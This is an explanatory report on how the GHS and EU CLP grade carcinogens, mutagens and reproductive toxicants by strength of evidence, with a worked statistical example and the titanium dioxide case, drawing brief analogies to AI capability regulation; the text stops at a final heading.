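# Linking strength of evidence to legal duties: hazard categories in GHS and EU CLP, and what they offer AI regulation

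## What hazard categories measure

Hazard classification sorts chemicals by the kind of harm they can do and then grades them within each kind. Many countries now use one scheme, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which a United Nations committee maintains as a model for national law. The European Union applies it through Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). For substances that may be carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR substances), the grade records how strong the evidence of harm is, with the harm classed as known, presumed or suspected. Other laws attach bans, permits and workplace rules to these grades, so suspicion alone has some legal effect.

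AI regulators have a similar problem. Many AI safety rules depend on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards should apply, and the evidence often does not settle whether it has. Could duties on AI developers instead depend on graded levels of evidence, as duties on chemical suppliers do?

### Hazard and risk

Hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, whatever the exposure. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm at a given exposure. Caustic drain cleaner burns skin, so it poses a serious risk to a small child if the bottle is left open on the kitchen floor, but almost none if it is locked in a high cupboard. The hazard and its category are the same in both places, because classification depends only on what is in the bottle.

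The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2019), the eighth revised edition of the scheme, gives the relation as a simple formula:

hazard × exposure = risk

Risk depends on hazard and exposure, but nobody can calculate it from the two because hazard has no common unit. A firm can still lower risk by choosing a less hazardous substance or by reducing contact with the one it has. Classification informs only the hazard side. The classifier gathers the relevant data on a substance, reviews them to see what hazards they show, and compares them with agreed criteria to decide whether the substance counts as hazardous and to what degree. The classifier does not consider how many tonnes a firm sells, who handles them or whether those people wear gloves. *Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants*, a guide to the CLP criteria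 as of July 2025 from the French national research centre (CNRS), states that classifying a substance as a carcinogen gives no information about the level of cancer risk that using it may bring.

In practice, classification and labelling rules do not always separate hazard from exposure and risk. The GHS does not cover the labelling of medicines at the point where patients take them, because patients take a known dose on purpose and the package leaflet describes risks that a drug regulator has already weighed. It still covers the workers who make and ship medicines. UNITAR (2024), the United Nations' training institute, notes that countries may also choose a risk-based approach for consumer products. American workplace law also takes exposure into account. According to the SCHC-OSHA Alliance's *Carcinogenicity* (2025), an information sheet on the US rules, the duty to classify covers carcinogens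 to which employees could be exposed in normal use or a foreseeable emergency. The federal workplace regulator interprets this as excluding substances bound so tightly into a material that no exposure can occur. The EU keeps closer to hazard alone. Annys (2025), in *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, a presentation from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), describes classification under CLP as based on intrinsic properties and not on risk.

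### The model and the laws built on it

Before the GHS, a substance could count as a carcinogen in one country but not in another, and an exporter might need several labels for the same drum. The 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro called for a single scheme by 2000. Experts assembled the GHS mainly from American, Canadian and European rules and the UN's recommendations on transporting dangerous goods. The first edition came out in 2003.

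A sub-committee of government experts keeps the GHS up to date. It has 36 full member states, meets twice a year in Geneva and completes a set of amendments every two years, according to its secretary (García Couto (2025), in *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*). The current edition, Revision 11, appeared on the website of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe on 12 September 2025, according to the consultancy CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*. It adds a category for substances that contribute to global warming. García Couto lists no change to the carcinogen categories among Revision 11's main updates, but the sub-committee's programme for 2025 and 2026 includes the criteria for germ cell mutagens, substances that cause heritable mutations.

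The GHS has no legal force until a state writes it into law, and a state can adopt only parts of it under what is officially called the "building block approach". Each kind of hazard is a block, and so is each grade within it. A government may leave blocks out, but it may not alter the criteria of those it adopts, and if it adopts one grade it should adopt every higher grade of the same hazard. A country could therefore regulate known and presumed carcinogens, ignore suspected ones, and still be applying the GHS correctly. Governments can therefore choose whether to regulate on suspicion alone. The transport sector has used the same freedom to leave out chronic effects such as cancer, because it expects exposures to be short.

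States also adopt new editions of the GHS at different speeds. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, records that Australia finished moving from the third to the seventh revised edition in January 2023 and that the United States issued its rule for the same change in May 2024. Canada adopted the seventh edition with some provisions of the eighth. Japan's government publishes a list of recommended classifications that companies need not follow. A chemical's "GHS category" therefore always depends on which edition is used and which state's version of it. The SCHC-OSHA Alliance warns American firms that following a different revision can put them in breach of the US standard. An international framework on chemicals adopted in September 2023 calls on all governments to implement the GHS by 2030.

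The main EU instrument is CLP, which entered into force in January 2009 and replaced two older directives. It adopted almost all the GHS categories, but left out a few, including the weakest grade of acute toxicity. It has also added its own classes for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with the hormone system, and for substances that persist in the environment. Endocrine disruptors fall into Category 1 (known or presumed) or Category 2 (suspected), following the pattern used for CMR substances. The GHS has no class for endocrine disruptors yet, and Annys reports that the European Commission now has a duty to promote criteria for one at the UN.

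CLP works alongside REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, the EU law on registering, testing and restricting chemicals. The GHS does not require any testing, so classifiers use whatever data exist. In the EU, many of these data come from REACH, which requires manufacturers and importers to register their substances with ECHA and submit information on their properties, with more required at higher tonnages. CLP sets the rules for assigning a hazard category from those data. REACH is also one of the laws under which the EU then bans a substance or requires a permit for its use.

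Because there is no duty to test, a missing category may mean only that a substance has no data. In the United Nations decision chart for carcinogens, a substance with no carcinogenicity data ends at "classification not possible", while one with data that fall short of the criteria ends at "not classified". Neither gets a cancer warning, so a buyer who sees only the label cannot tell whether the substance was examined.

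### Potency and evidence

A hazard class is a kind of harm, such as carcinogenicity or flammability, and a hazard category is a grade within that class. A substance can belong to several classes, with a different category in each. According to the United Nations, categories compare "hazard severity within a hazard class" and should not be used to compare hazards across classes.

The definition fits acute toxicity well, which is the harm done by a single dose or a short exposure. The measure is the LD50, the single dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rat is the preferred animal for swallowed doses. Category 1 covers substances with an oral LD50 of 5 mg/kg or less. Category 2 runs from there to 50, Category 3 to 300, Category 4 to 2,000 and Category 5, which CLP omits, to 5,000. Scaled by body weight to a 70 kg adult, which is crude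 because people and rats differ in more than size, the upper limit of Category 1 is about a third of a gram and that of Category 4 is 140 grams. These categories grade potency, so a lower category number means that less of the substance will kill.

The categories for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants (CMR) measure strength of evidence. A carcinogen's category depends on how well the studies support the claim that it causes cancer in humans, and there is no fixed rule for how the dose needed to cause cancer affects the category.

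| Category | Status as a human carcinogen | What the classification mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Known | Studies of people |
| 1B | Presumed | Studies of animals |
| 2 | Suspected | Human or animal studies that are not convincing enough for 1A or 1B |

Mutagens and reproductive toxicants have the same three grades, based on different tests. The full criteria take some judgement to apply, but the order of the grades is clear. Grades 1A and 1B differ mainly in the source of the evidence. A 1B substance may have been studied very well in animals, but it remains uncertain whether the results apply to humans. The evidence for grade 2 is less convincing than for 1B.

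The evidence that a Category 2 carcinogen causes cancer is weaker than for one in Category 1, but the substance is not necessarily less potent. For example, suppose several well-run studies of one solvent, in rats and in mice, find a small and consistent rise in malignant tumours. That solvent goes into Category 1B. A second solvent has only one study, which found many more tumours at a lower dose, but it goes into Category 2 because reviewers have unresolved doubts about how the laboratory ran the experiment. A worker who picked the second solvent for its milder category could be picking the more dangerous one. Better studies might later move it up to 1B or clear it.

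The two scales are partly linked. A strong carcinogen is easier to detect than a weak one, and under the definitions that the GHS borrows from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a single animal study can in exceptional cases count as sufficient evidence if malignant tumours occur to an unusual degree. Tumours that appear only at excessive, severely toxic doses count for less. Category 1 carcinogens should therefore be somewhat more potent on average than those in Category 2, but the category is a poor guide to the potency of any single substance.

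GHS labels can use the same term for severity in one hazard class and for strength of evidence in another, which makes the two easy to confuse. "Warning", the milder of the two GHS signal words, appears on a Category 4 acute poison because it takes a large dose to do harm, and on a Category 2 carcinogen because the proof that it causes cancer is incomplete. The full hazard statements make the difference clearer, since "Harmful if swallowed" describes an effect and "Suspected of causing cancer" describes a state of knowledge. The code 1A also changes its meaning from class to class. For substances that corrode skin, 1A means that an exposure of three minutes or less destroyed tissue in at least one test animal, and 1B and 1C mark slower damage, up to four hours. For carcinogens, 1A means that the evidence in humans is stronger than for 1B.

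### What follows from a category

A hazard category on its own creates few duties. The United Nations did not design the GHS to harmonise risk assessment or decisions on managing risk, such as how much of a vapour a worker may breathe, and leaves those to national authorities. Once a hazard has been classified, the authorities may consider how likely harm is in a particular use before they decide what anyone must do.

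CLP works the same way. A supplier who classifies a solvent as a Category 1B carcinogen must label and package it accordingly and notify ECHA. These are mostly duties to inform. REACH and workplace law, which use the CLP categories in their conditions for each duty, impose the heavier consequences, such as limits on sale to the public, permits for continued use and an employer's duty to look for a substitute. Moving a substance from Category 2 to Category 1B is formally a finding about evidence, but it can change what the companies that make or use the substance may sell and how they must run a factory, even though the substance itself has not changed.

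## Assigning a category from the evidence

Assessors decide whether a substance is a carcinogen under CLP using section 3.6 of the regulation's Annex I, reproduced in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*. They make two linked judgements. To judge the strength of the evidence, they count tumours in human and animal studies and test whether the differences are statistically significant. They also consider everything else that affects how likely the substance is to cause cancer in people, such as how the tumours developed. These judgements make up the weight of evidence, which assessors use to place the substance in Category 1A (known), 1B (presumed) or 2 (suspected), or to leave it unclassified.

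### Grading the studies

The assessor begins by collecting all existing data from reliable and acceptable studies. A category may depend on a single experiment, so disputes can start at this stage, as the one over titanium dioxide did.

Human evidence comes mostly from observational research such as cohort studies, which follow a group of exposed people and compare their cancer rate with that of others. Nobody assigns workers to a factory at random, so a higher rate may have another cause. If the exposed workers also smoke more, for example, smoking confounds the result. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Guideline for the classification of carcinogenic substances* (2023), which sets out how this advisory body assesses workplace chemicals, warns that standard checklists for study quality work poorly on observational cancer studies. Its committee instead lists the features that most affect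 each study's quality, then judges the studies together.

CLP grades human evidence that a substance causes cancer as sufficient or limited, using definitions from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Evidence is sufficient when studies have established a causal relationship, meaning that they found a positive relationship between exposure and cancer and assessors could rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". It is limited when there is a positive association and a causal explanation is credible, but assessors cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with the same confidence.

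The usual animal test exposes rats or mice to the substance for two years. Animal evidence is sufficient if the substance caused more malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can also be enough if tumours increased in both sexes. A single study in one sex is sufficient only if the tumours are unusual in number, site, type or age at onset, or if there are strong findings at several sites.

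Animal evidence is limited if it suggests an effect but has a weakness that prevents a firm conclusion. CLP gives four examples:

- All the evidence comes from one experiment.
- There are unresolved questions about how the laboratory designed, ran or interpreted the study.
- The substance increased only benign tumours, or growths that may never become cancer.
- The substance only promoted tumours, and did so in a narrow range of tissues.

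The definitions for animal evidence refer to the number of species and studies, but CLP does not set a significance level, a minimum number of tumours or a minimum cohort size.

### From grades to a category

The text of CLP describes how the grades lead to a category. The Health Council of the Netherlands has turned the same criteria into a decision table, which it uses to advise the Dutch government. The Council adds two grades for each kind of study: inadequate evidence, where there is little or no data, and evidence suggesting that the substance does not cause cancer. The table below compares the Council's results with those that follow from the wording of CLP.

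| Human evidence | Animal evidence | CLP wording | Health Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | 1A | 1A |
| Limited | Sufficient | 1B | 1A |
| Limited | Limited | 2, or 1B case by case | 1B |
| Limited | Inadequate | 2 | 2 |
| Limited | Suggests no effect | No fixed rule | None |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | 1B | 1B |
| Inadequate | Limited | 2 | 2 |
| Inadequate | Inadequate, or suggests no effect | None | None |
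| Suggests no effect | Sufficient | No fixed rule | 2 |
| Suggests no effect | Limited | No fixed rule | None |
| Suggests no effect | Inadequate, or suggests no effect | None | None |

Limited evidence from human studies or animal studies alone supports only Category 2. If a substance has limited evidence of both kinds, CLP allows assessors to presume that it causes cancer in humans and to choose 1B. This makes sense because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. For example, smoking might explain extra cancers among factory workers but not tumours in laboratory rats. CLP leaves the decision to scientific judgement in each case, while the Dutch table makes 1B the normal result.

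The two columns also differ where human evidence is limited and animal evidence is sufficient. Under CLP, a carcinogen is "known" only if human studies have established causation, so a substance whose link to human cancer is unresolved stays in 1B. The Health Council's written criteria allow 1A for such a substance "in some cases", and its table gives 1A as the default. The committee may depart from the table if the science supports it.

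The Dutch Health Council also divides unclassified substances into two groups that EU law does not distinguish. Category 3 is for substances with insufficient data, and Category 4 is for those that are probably not carcinogenic to humans.

### Adjusting for other factors

CLP lists eleven factors that can raise or lower concern, and says that a full list would be very long. It does not assign them scores. The weight of each factor depends on how much evidence there is about it and how coherent that evidence is.

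Several of the factors concern the tumours themselves. Some strains of laboratory animal often develop certain tumours without any exposure, and this background makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a study has 50 animals in each group, and seven more animals have tumours in the dosed group than in the control group. If the counts are 7 dosed animals and 0 controls, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 0.6% of the time. If they are 27 and 20, it would do so about 12% of the time. The Health Council asks for robust statistics where the background is high. It also notes that unusually early tumours may point to a carcinogen even when the final count is no higher than normal.

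Malignant tumours usually support Category 1B and benign ones Category 2, though signs that benign tumours arose from mutations can justify 1B. Tumours in several species or at several sites strengthen the case. Tumours in only one sex need an explanation, such as an organ that only that sex has, or a difference between the sexes in hormones or in how they break the substance down.

Tumours are also weaker evidence if they appear only at severely toxic doses. A dose above what the animals can tolerate may kill cells, and the tissue's regrowth can then lead to tumours even if the substance cannot cause them at lower doses.

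A substance that causes tumours by one route of exposure normally counts as a carcinogen by all routes, although the Health Council may choose Category 2 if the tumours followed injection into the abdomen or a vein. CLP allows a classification to be limited to one route only if there is conclusive proof that no other route presents the hazard. The DGUV's *List of carcinogenic, germ-cell mutagenic and reprotoxic substances (CMR substances)* (2026), the German accident insurers' compilation of EU and German classifications, includes many nickel compounds with such a classification. Their hazard statement covers only cancer from inhalation.

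An untested substance can also receive a category, even 1A, if it closely resembles a known carcinogen and other evidence supports the comparison. CLP gives the example of dyes related to benzidine, which form some of the same products in the body as benzidine does. The DGUV lists benzidine in 1A and benzidine-based dyes in 1B, except for dyes that have their own entries.

The last factor is the mode of action, the chain of biological events by which the substance causes a tumour. Evidence that the substance causes mutations in living animals raises concern, because genetic changes are central to cancer. With such evidence, the Health Council can treat a single study in one species and sex as sufficient. But if the chain of events cannot happen in people, the animal tumours do not support a classification.

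### Two presumptions in favour of caution

CLP sets a default for cases where it is unclear whether an animal result applies to humans. As the CNRS guide restates the rule, a substance that caused tumours in well-performed animal studies is a presumed or suspected human carcinogen unless there is strong evidence that the mechanism is not relevant for humans. The assessor can therefore classify the substance without showing that the mechanism operates in people, and a company that wants to avoid classification has to provide strong evidence that it does not.

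CLP's other presumption is that lowering the level of concern generally requires more complete information than raising it. A positive mutation test may be enough to make an assessor more worried about a rat tumour. To dismiss the tumour, the assessor would need to know how it formed and why that process would not occur in humans, and to consider whether another process could also be at work.

Both presumptions reduce the number of missed carcinogens but cause some false alarms. They can be costly for the maker of a substance that causes tumours in rodents but is harmless to people, because research into the mechanism can take years. Favourable evidence can still lead to a lower category. For example, the Health Council may put a substance with two positive animal studies in Category 2 instead of 1B if there are also negative studies.

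The Health Council applies similar caution after classification, when it advises on exposure limits for carcinogens in Category 1. It assumes that a substance which damages DNA directly has no safe dose, and that other carcinogens have one. If it cannot establish the mechanism, it treats the substance as one that damages DNA directly until new data show otherwise.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a laboratory gives a high dose of a solvent to 50 male rats and keeps another 50 as controls. After two years, 15 dosed rats and 2 controls have malignant tumours of the same organ. Female rats show no increase in tumours, and the dose was not severely toxic.

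Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a result if the solvent has no effect. There are 17 rats with tumours among 100. If the solvent did nothing, those 17 would be spread between the two groups by chance. The test adds up the probabilities that 15, 16 or all 17 of them would be in the dosed group:

P = [C(50,15) × C(50,2) + C(50,16) × C(50,1) + C(50,17) × C(50,0)] / C(100,17) ≈ 0.00045

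Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k animals from n. The probability is about 1 in 2,200, or 0.0009 if the test also counts equally large differences in the other direction. A study of this kind examines many organs in both sexes, so a few low probabilities will occur by chance. If the laboratory made 40 such comparisons, a standard correction would multiply the 1 in 2,200 probability by 40, giving about 0.018, which is still low.

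The solvent nevertheless goes into Category 2, because one experiment in one sex counts as limited evidence under CLP. The statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show that the laboratory ran the study properly or that other animals would react the same way. An assessor who considered tumours in 30% of the dosed males "unusual" could argue for Category 1B.

The table shows what happens as more evidence arrives.

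| Evidence added | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Category under CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in male rats | None | Limited | 2 |
| Malignant tumours in mice, in a second well-run study | None | Sufficient | 1B |
| A cohort study that finds more cancer in exposed workers but has no data on smoking | Limited | Sufficient | 1B |
| A second cohort study that records smoking and rules out chance and bias | Sufficient | Sufficient | 1A |
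| Proof that the rodent mechanism does not occur in humans | Sufficient | Not relevant to humans | 1A |

Under the Dutch table, the solvent would reach 1A one step earlier, with the study that lacks data on smoking. At the next step, the Health Council would be stricter than CLP's wording, because it calls human evidence sufficient only if more than one study has excluded chance, bias and confounding. This stricter requirement would not change the category, because the solvent would already be in 1A.

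Proof that the rodent mechanism does not operate in humans would not lower the final category, because the human studies now support 1A without the animal evidence. Some other mechanism must be causing the workers' cancers. If the same proof had arrived straight after the mouse study, it would have left no relevant evidence, and the solvent would have lost its classification. After the first cohort study, it would have left only limited human evidence, which supports Category 2 under CLP. Under the Dutch table, the result would be Category 2 if the committee treated the animal evidence as inadequate, or no classification if it treated that evidence as a sign of no effect.

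The proof would also have to cover both species. If it covered only the rat tumours, the mouse tumours would still count as evidence. They would support Category 2 if they came from one experiment in one sex, and could support Category 1B if they appeared in both sexes.

### Mutagens and reproductive toxicants

Germ cell mutagens act on eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them. Category 1A in this class requires positive evidence from studies of human populations. The CNRS guide gives three ways into 1B:

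- a positive test for heritable mutations in the germ cells of living mammals
- a positive test for mutations in other body cells of living mammals, together with some evidence that the substance can also affect germ cells
- a positive test in human germ cells, such as sperm with the wrong number of chromosomes, without proof that the damage passes to children

The third of these shows how demanding 1A is, because even damage seen in the sperm of exposed men leads only to 1B. Mutations in other body cells of mammals, without evidence about germ cells, generally lead to Category 2.

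No substance in the DGUV's list of September 2026 is in Category 1A for mutagenicity, so 1B is currently the highest category that a mutagen reaches in practice. Benzene is a known carcinogen but only a presumed mutagen. The Health Council explains that most hereditary disease has no known cause and that its frequency varies between populations. Mutations also occur at random across the genome, so one chemical is unlikely to produce one recognisable disorder that researchers could trace to it. The council thinks that deep sequencing of germ cells, which reads the same stretches of DNA many times to find rare changes, might one day supply the missing evidence.

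The criteria for mutagens also lag behind testing science. The CNRS guide, which gives the rules as of July 2025, still lists the mouse heritable translocation test and tests for unscheduled DNA synthesis and sister chromatid exchange as possible methods. The Health Council reported in 2023 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes standard test guidelines, had withdrawn some such tests or downgraded them to indicators because of doubts about their validity. The council still considers their results but gives them less weight.

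The GHS sub-committee is now reviewing these criteria. According to *Global Shifts in Chemical Safety*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, a technical committee on genetic toxicology found too little evidence that a substance must be a germ cell mutagen just because it causes mutations in other cells and is present in the blood. From this, some members of the working group concluded that the criteria need not change, while others wanted, as a precaution, to accept weaker evidence than Category 1B now requires. The group has also discussed moving the present 1B into 1A. The Netherlands and the United States have separately suggested that the GHS should also cover mutations in other body cells. Substances now suspected of causing heritable mutations would then meet the Category 1 criteria for mutations in other body cells, on the same data.

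Reproductive toxicants are substances that damage fertility or the developing child. The DGUV lists warfarin, carbon monoxide and lead in the top grade, 1A, for harm to development. A substance can have different grades for different effects. For example, most lead compounds are known to harm the unborn child but only suspected of damaging fertility. Effects on breastfed babies have a separate category without grades.

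Category 1B for carcinogenicity normally requires more than one positive animal result, but one good positive study may be enough to classify a substance as a reproductive toxicant. The main difficulty is that a sick mother may have sick offspring for reasons unrelated to any specific effect on reproduction. CLP again takes a cautious approach and counts effects in the offspring even at doses that harm the mother, unless someone can show that those effects are only a secondary result of her illness. However, if more than 10% of the mothers die at a given dose, assessors do not normally use the data from that dose.

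CLP also has a more explicit rule on doubtful human relevance for reproductive toxicity than for carcinogens. If the mechanism raises doubt about whether an effect would occur in people, Category 2 may be more suitable than 1B. If the mechanism is conclusively irrelevant to people, the substance is not classified for that effect. Weak human studies backed by adequate animal studies point to 1B, so the reproductive criteria have no counterpart to the Dutch default for carcinogens, which moves such substances into 1A.

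### Endocrine disruptors and persistent substances

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) added endocrine disruption to CLP. Its criteria are mandatory from 1 May 2025 for new substances and from 1 November 2026 for those already on the market. An assessor must find that the substance interacts with the hormone system, that it has an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring, and that a biologically plausible link connects the two. Existing scientific knowledge can establish the link without any experiment on the substance itself. Adverse effects that are only a general consequence of other toxic effects do not count.

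Category 1 is not divided into 1A and 1B. The evidence for it may come from humans, animals or non-animal methods that predict effects equally well, such as cell tests or computer models. Category 2 requires evidence of the same three things, but that evidence can be less convincing. "Serious doubt" about whether the adverse effect matters for humans can move a substance from Category 1 to Category 2, and conclusive proof that the effect does not matter for humans removes the classification. A parallel class covers harm to wildlife, where the effect has to matter for a population and not just for individual animals.

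According to recital 10 of the regulation, the Commission put known or presumed endocrine disruptors in one category and suspected ones in another because the scientific evidence of endocrine disruption can differ in strength.

The same regulation took the opposite approach to substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It added a class with two groups: persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances (PBT), and very persistent, very bioaccumulative ones (vPvB). These groups differ in the properties of the substances and not in the strength of the evidence. The limits are numerical:

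| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Concentration in aquatic organisms relative to the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |

A substance meets the persistence criterion if its half-life exceeds any one of the limits, including those for sediment. A PBT substance must also be toxic, for example by harming aquatic life in long-term tests at concentrations below 0.01 mg per litre.

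In Recital 14, the Commission explained why there is no "suspected PBT" category. It argued that the criteria already require strong scientific evidence. It added that screening data, such as a quick test of whether a chemical breaks down easily, serve a different purpose from classification, and that a category based on them would cover too many substances and overlap heavily with existing environmental classes.

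The argument from high scientific strength is weak on its own, because Category 1 for carcinogens also requires strong evidence and CLP still has a category for suspected carcinogens. The argument about screening is better, because a screening test is meant to pick out substances that need a closer look, and many of those will turn out not to be persistent. A category for suspected hazards is useful only where assessors can tell real grounds for suspicion from a routine screening result. The same would apply to suspected dangerous capabilities in AI models.

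Evidence grades still affect PBT classification through the toxicity criterion, though not consistently. A substance meets that criterion if it is a known or presumed carcinogen. Being a suspected carcinogen or a suspected endocrine disruptor is not enough, but being a suspected reproductive toxicant is.

### Different conclusions from the same data

Toxicologists have raised concerns that the carcinogen criteria are too loosely defined, so assessors can reach different conclusions from the same data. Assessors can disagree about what counts as "reasonable confidence", an "unusual degree" or "strong evidence", and CLP leaves several decisions to case-by-case judgement. Comparisons between assessors have found such disagreement in practice.

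In one response, a group of toxicologists working for a research centre funded by chemical companies proposed a series of questions for assessing rodent studies. Each question leads either to a classification or to the next question. The assessor first asks whether the laboratory tested a relevant form of the substance, whether the study design was relevant to human exposure and whether the substance caused the effect seen in the animals. The assessor then asks whether exposure of the affected tissue was relevant to humans, whether there is an established mode of action and whether that mode applies to people, and finally asks about potency.

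A fixed order should make it easier to see where two assessors disagree. The scheme still requires judgement, and its designers wanted only people with informed scientific opinion to use it. It also goes beyond the CLP criteria by considering potency, which has no fixed role in assigning a carcinogen to a category under CLP, and by asking about realistic exposure, which brings back some of the risk assessment that classification is supposed to leave out. Both changes would tend to help a manufacturer whose substance causes tumours only at high doses. The scheme does not cover human studies.

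Official guidance follows the legal text more closely. ECHA wrote its guidance on the CLP criteria mainly for manufacturers and importers, but expected national authorities and the Commission to use it too. The Health Council adapted its explanations of the additional factors from the 2017 edition. The Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA updates CLP guidance to include endocrine disruption* reports that ECHA published a new five-part edition on 13 November 2024, with added advice on endocrine disruptors and persistent substances, and that an OECD expert group was divided over how to identify endocrine disruptors. In the United States, the workplace standard's appendix on classifying carcinogens is non-mandatory, according to the SCHC-OSHA Alliance.

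Guidance can make assessors within one institution more consistent without making institutions agree with each other. The Dutch committee follows the CLP criteria and draws on ECHA's guidance, but using its own table, it would classify the invented solvent as a known human carcinogen on evidence that supports only "presumed" under the wording of CLP.

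## Who decides the category, and how it is challenged

Two assessors can apply the same criteria and put a substance in different categories, so the choice of assessor can determine which duties apply. CLP leaves most classifications to suppliers. For the hazards the EU considers most serious, including every category of carcinogen, mutagen and reproductive toxicant, public authorities normally decide the classification and write it into law. Companies can challenge these classifications in court, as makers and users of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, have done successfully.

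### Self-classification by suppliers

Under self-classification, a manufacturer, an importer or a firm that uses the chemical in its own products applies the criteria and assigns the category. No authority approves the category before the chemical goes on sale. The firm reports it to ECHA, which publishes it in an inventory, and the firm must review it when new information appears.

The supplier usually knows the substance best but also bears the cost of a severe category, so it has a reason to read doubtful evidence leniently. Terms such as "reasonable confidence" leave room to do so. Suppliers often notify different categories for the same substance. An AI developer that graded the evidence about its own model would have the same conflict of interest.

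The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which revised CLP, requires suppliers to explain some of these differences. Since July 2026, a supplier has had to give ECHA its reason for notifying a category that is milder than the most severe one in the inventory or stricter than all the others. ECHA must ask for a correction when it considers an entry incomplete, incorrect or obsolete, but it does not assign the category itself.

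The 2024 revision also set deadlines for changing labels. A supplier would have six months to relabel after learning that a product belongs in a more severe category, and 18 months for most other changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed the start of these deadlines, and of new rules on label format, advertising and online sales, to January 2028 because the Commission had proposed to simplify the requirements. In November 2026, EU ministers approved a further delay to January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). Until the deadlines apply, a supplier who moves a product to a stricter category must change the label "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline.

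### Harmonised classification by authorities

A harmonised classification of a substance is an entry in Annex VI to CLP, and it binds every supplier in the EU. A company that interprets the data differently must still use the category in the entry, even if it would choose a stricter one. Suppliers still self-classify for any hazard or physical form of the substance that the entry does not cover.

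Harmonisation was already the normal route for CMR substances and substances that cause allergies when inhaled. The 2024 revision added endocrine disruptors, in both categories, and several groups of persistent substances. Authorities harmonise the whole classification for active ingredients of pesticides and biocides.

The procedure begins with a dossier that proposes a category and sets out the evidence. A national authority can submit one for any substance, but a company can do so only if Annex VI has no entry yet for that substance and hazard. A company with new evidence about an existing entry must take it to a national authority, which may refuse to pursue it. Since December 2024, the Commission has also been able to ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal, because national authorities have few staff for this work. Proposals should cover groups of similar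 substances where the science allows, to save effort and reduce animal testing.

Anyone planning to submit a dossier must first tell ECHA, which publishes the names of the substance and the submitter within a week. ECHA later publishes the dossier for comment, normally for 60 days. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) then gives an opinion on the category. If the Commission finds harmonisation appropriate, it adopts a delegated act, a law made under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council of member states. Either body can block the act by objecting.

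The table sets the current time limits beside the time that each stage took for titanium dioxide.

| Stage | Time limit | Titanium dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| RAC's opinion | 18 months from the proposal | About 16 months, to September 2017 |
| Commission's delegated act | Preferably by the end of the calendar year after the opinion | About 25 months, to October 2019 |
| Objections from Parliament or Council | Two months, with a possible extension of two more | Publication in February 2020, after about four and a half months |
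| Start of the new duties | Usually 18 months after the act enters into force | About 19 months, to October 2021 |

If every stage took the full time set for it, it would take between four and five and a half years to get from the dossier to a binding category. Titanium dioxide took five years and four months. The slowest stage was the Commission's, for which the law still sets only a target. Under the present target, the Commission would have aimed to act by the end of 2018, about nine months earlier than it did.

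The Commission has two faster routes. In urgent cases it can use an accelerated procedure for the delegated act. The 2024 revision also allows it to copy certain existing findings into Annex VI without asking RAC again. For example, a substance already identified as an endocrine disruptor under REACH can go straight into Category 1, because the criteria are equivalent. The postponements of 2025 and 2026 concern labels and sales information and leave the harmonisation procedure in force.

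### A scientific opinion and a legal act

RAC consists of experts whom member states nominate and ECHA's management board appoints. They decide which category the evidence supports. Their opinion creates no duties for suppliers until the Commission acts. The Commission decides whether EU-wide harmonisation is appropriate and, if so, gives the category legal force. It consults national officials on the draft, but it relies on RAC for the toxicology.

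The reasons for a category are mostly in RAC's opinion, but the Commission's act gives the category legal force. A company that objects to a classification sues the Commission over the act, though the dispute is likely to be about RAC's reading of the studies. In the titanium dioxide case, as the law firm ALTIUS explains in *Titanium dioxide* (2025), the court treated an error in RAC's opinion as the Commission's own because the Commission had relied on it.

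### The classification of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In May 2016, ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, proposed to classify it as a Category 1B carcinogen by inhalation. Interested parties commented on the proposal, and on 14 September 2017 RAC agreed by consensus on Category 2.

The Commission followed RAC. It consulted the public on a draft in early 2019 and adopted the regulation on 4 October that year. The entry covered only titanium dioxide powder in which at least 1% of the material is particles 10 micrometres or less across, which are small enough to inhale.

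The Commission added an explanatory note, Note W, to the entry. According to the note, the cancer hazard arises when people inhale enough fine dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles. The note also states that it describes the substance's toxicity and is not a criterion for classification.

A Category 2 entry brings a cancer warning and some restrictions. In 2020, manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide challenged its Category 2 entry in three court actions. Their supporters included trade associations for the European chemical industry and for paint makers on both sides of the Atlantic, while Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and ECHA supported the Commission (General Court of the European Union, *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022).

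### The lung overload calculation

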